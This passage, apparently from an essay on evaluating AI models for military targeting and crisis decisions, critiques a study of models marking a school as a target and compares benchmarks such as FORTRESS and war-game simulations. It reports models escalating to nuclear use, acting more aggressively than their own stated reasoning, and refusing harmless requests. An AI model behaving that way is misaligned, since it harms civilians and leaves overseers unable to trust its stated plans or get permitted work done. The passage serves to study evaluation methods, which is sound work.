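But the intervals apply only to this school in these photographs. Repeated requests about one site, like repeated flights by one drone, can't show how often the model would mark other schools. If that rate is near 69%, testers would need about 83 different schools, each shown once, to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

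The Minab school isn't a typical school either. It stands beside a military compound and was once part of one, and the researchers chose it because a real strike had gone wrong there. It is a good hard case because it closely resembles a barracks, but the wall and the playground give a careful observer some clues that it is a school. Because the site is so unusual, the 69% is very weak evidence about schools in ordinary streets.

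It isn't clear whether the school counts as a novel case, because newspapers around the world described the strike and satellite pictures of the site circulated widely. A model trained on that coverage might recognise the site, which could make it more cautious or lead it to associate the site with military targets.

In some requests, the researchers also limited the model to three targets. The result then depends on how the model ranks the buildings. If it ranks the school fourth, the school is left off the list even though the model still classifies it as a target. Testers should therefore report results from limited and unlimited requests separately.

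The researchers could fairly easily extend this test to measure missed threats too. The photographs already show a military compound, so they could have experts outline its buildings and count how many each model finds. They could then add photographs of other towns, with schools beside bases, schools far from any base, and former schools that an army has taken over. Without the last group, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring anything that looks like a school.

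### What the companies said

Anthropic told Bloomberg that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users for such use. According to IBTimes UK, it called the results unacceptable and said it had begun work on further safeguards before the report came out. Its spokesman added that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. The company argued that the study assessed Claude's image recognition rather than its competence in any real operation. The study didn't test real operations, but it didn't measure the accuracy of image recognition either.

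OpenAI said that it prohibits such uses of its public models, suspends accounts that break the rules, and is developing safeguards for requests involving drones. Google said its models aren't designed for these purposes and that it forbids their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek didn't reply to Bloomberg. The Pentagon declined to comment on outside reports but said it was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence.

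Vals AI never encountered an automatic filter that blocked a request, and rules are no use to a tester unless something enforces them. According to CNews, one of the companies described this gap as among the most serious in its defences.

Jaff and Ozerov acknowledge that they didn't test accuracy, legal compliance or performance inside a real weapon, and that they had no access to the versions of these models made for governments. They also think large language models are still too slow to steer an attack drone. Their main worry is that somebody could have a commercial model label thousands of hours of drone video, then use those labels to train a program small enough to fit on a drone.

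Training a small program on a large model's labels would reduce accuracy as well as increase the risk of misuse. The program might learn to ignore occasional random errors, but if the large model consistently labels ambulances as targets, the program will learn to do the same. A test that used the same labels as its answers would then score each attack on an ambulance as correct.

### Tests that count both errors

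Testers of AI safeguards and of computer security have already built tests that include harmless cases, and their methods would carry over.

One recent test is FORTRESS, which Knight, Deshpande and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in 2025. They wrote 500 requests for help with subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. A model gets a risk score out of 100 for the help it gives with the harmful requests, and an over-refusal score for the harmless ones it refuses.

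| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 22 |
| o1 | 22 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 0.06 |

These models are all out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores best in the first column and DeepSeek-R1 in the second, so using only one column would lead to a different choice depending on the column. The trade-off between risk and over-refusal also varies between models. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 scores eight points higher on risk and 17 points lower on over-refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 44 points higher than o1 on risk, but less than four points lower on over-refusal.

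The trade-off also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, and the risk score were the share of harmful requests that succeed, choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet over DeepSeek-R1 would turn away about 340 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. The true figure would be much lower, because ordinary requests for recipes and spreadsheets are far easier than the twins.

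FORTRESS tests models on requests and Vals AI tests them on pictures, but the twin design would work for both. Vals AI's study came out more than a year later and didn't use it.

Computer security was slow to include harmless cases in its tests, even though Axelsson explained the base-rate problem in 2000. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a well-known series of evaluations in which its staff imitate real hacking groups and record which steps each security product detects. For years the main series did not test for false alarms, so a product could do well by raising an alarm at almost anything. In the round published in December 2024, which imitated two ransomware gangs and North Korean hackers, MITRE added harmless activity and recorded which products reacted to it.

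That was a big improvement, but the test doesn't cover novel threats, because MITRE picks groups whose methods are public and tells the companies which ones to expect. It has also let companies change their settings during the test and try again, which a real defender can't do against the same attack, though it notes where they did so. The next round, in 2025, added attacks on cloud services, but the test is voluntary, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out. The test is much less useful to buyers if the largest sellers can skip it.

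AI agents now do some of the sorting of security alerts, but public tests of that work are still incomplete. ExCyTIn-Bench, which Wu, Velazco and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published in 2025, gives an agent the logs from eight simulated attacks and asks questions that it can answer only by searching those logs. The best agent in the first results scored 0.37 out of 1. Newer models will have scored higher. But all the questions are about attacks, so the agent never has to decide that nothing is wrong. A security team that gets 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them about real attacks, mostly needs to know how well an agent dismisses the other 990.

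An older Microsoft dataset, GUIDE, has the opposite weakness. It contains about a million security incidents from real customers, labelled as true attacks, false alarms, or suspicious but harmless behaviour, so it can be used to measure both errors. However, its creators split the incidents so that the training and test portions have a similar mix of customers and alert types. A high score therefore shows that software can sort more alerts of the kinds it has already seen. Holding out whole alert types or whole customers from training would test unfamiliar cases without requiring new data.

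### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they start wars. This work measures something different from the tests above, though it often comes up in discussions of whether AI "escalates correctly".

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known study, in early 2024. Semafor's *AI models consistently favor using nuclear weapons in war games* (2024) describes how five models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic began arms races, went to war and sometimes used nuclear weapons. The researchers thought the models acted far more aggressively than people tend to in similar situations. All five models are now several generations old.

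Later models are not obviously less likely to escalate. The website Uncrowned Armory gives a second-hand account of a newer simulation in which models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the conflicts and never fully surrendered. Critics objected that the scoring may have rewarded escalation, in which case the models may only have been playing the game well.

Even if the 95% figure is sound, it isn't an error rate, because nobody decided beforehand which of those conflicts called for force. At the power station, a system that fires at a random 95% of tracks would fire as often as one that correctly fires only at the hostile tracks in a raid where 95% are hostile. Simulations without a right answer for each case measure a tendency to escalate, which may be very bad or, occasionally, justified.

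Knowing a model's tendencies is still useful, because a general doesn't need an error rate to decide to keep nuclear weapons away from a model that chooses them in nearly every crisis, whatever the other side does. According to the same account of the newer study, in 86% of cases the models escalated further than their own earlier reasoning had indicated. This figure compares a model's actions with its plans, so it doesn't depend on a right answer, and a large gap would be a reason for distrust in any crisis.

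*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) comes closer to measuring errors. Drinkall had models including GPT-4o act as agents in simulated conflicts lasting several turns, then scored which targets they chose. Two of the measures are the rates at which models chose civilian targets and dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armies. The other two are the average and highest numbers of civilian casualties that a model would accept. Unlike a general score for aggression, these measures rest on a definite fact about each target. But all four concern harm to civilians and none counts the attacks that a model should have stopped and didn't, so a model that never attacked anything would get a perfect score.

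A simulated crisis could measure both errors if its designers fixed the opponent's intentions before each run. Troops massing on the border would be about to invade in half of the runs and on exercise in the other half, with only slight differences in the evidence. Striking an army on exercise would count as a wrongful engagement, and ignoring an invasion would count as a miss. The designers would also have to keep some kinds of deception out of the practice runs, because a model might otherwise learn how they write bluffs.

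### The missing combination

Each of these tests has something the others lack. Vals AI used the site of a real strike that went wrong, FORTRESS includes matched benign cases, MITRE records reactions to harmless activity during a live test, GUIDE uses cases from real customers, and Drinkall follows decisions over several turns. No publicly known test combines whole types of threat and benign case held out of development, a threshold fixed in advance, counts of both missed threats and wrongful engagements for each object, and a separate count of refusals. Nor does any then give the same cases to people working with the software at wartime speed and to people working without it. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, but if so, outsiders cannot check the results.
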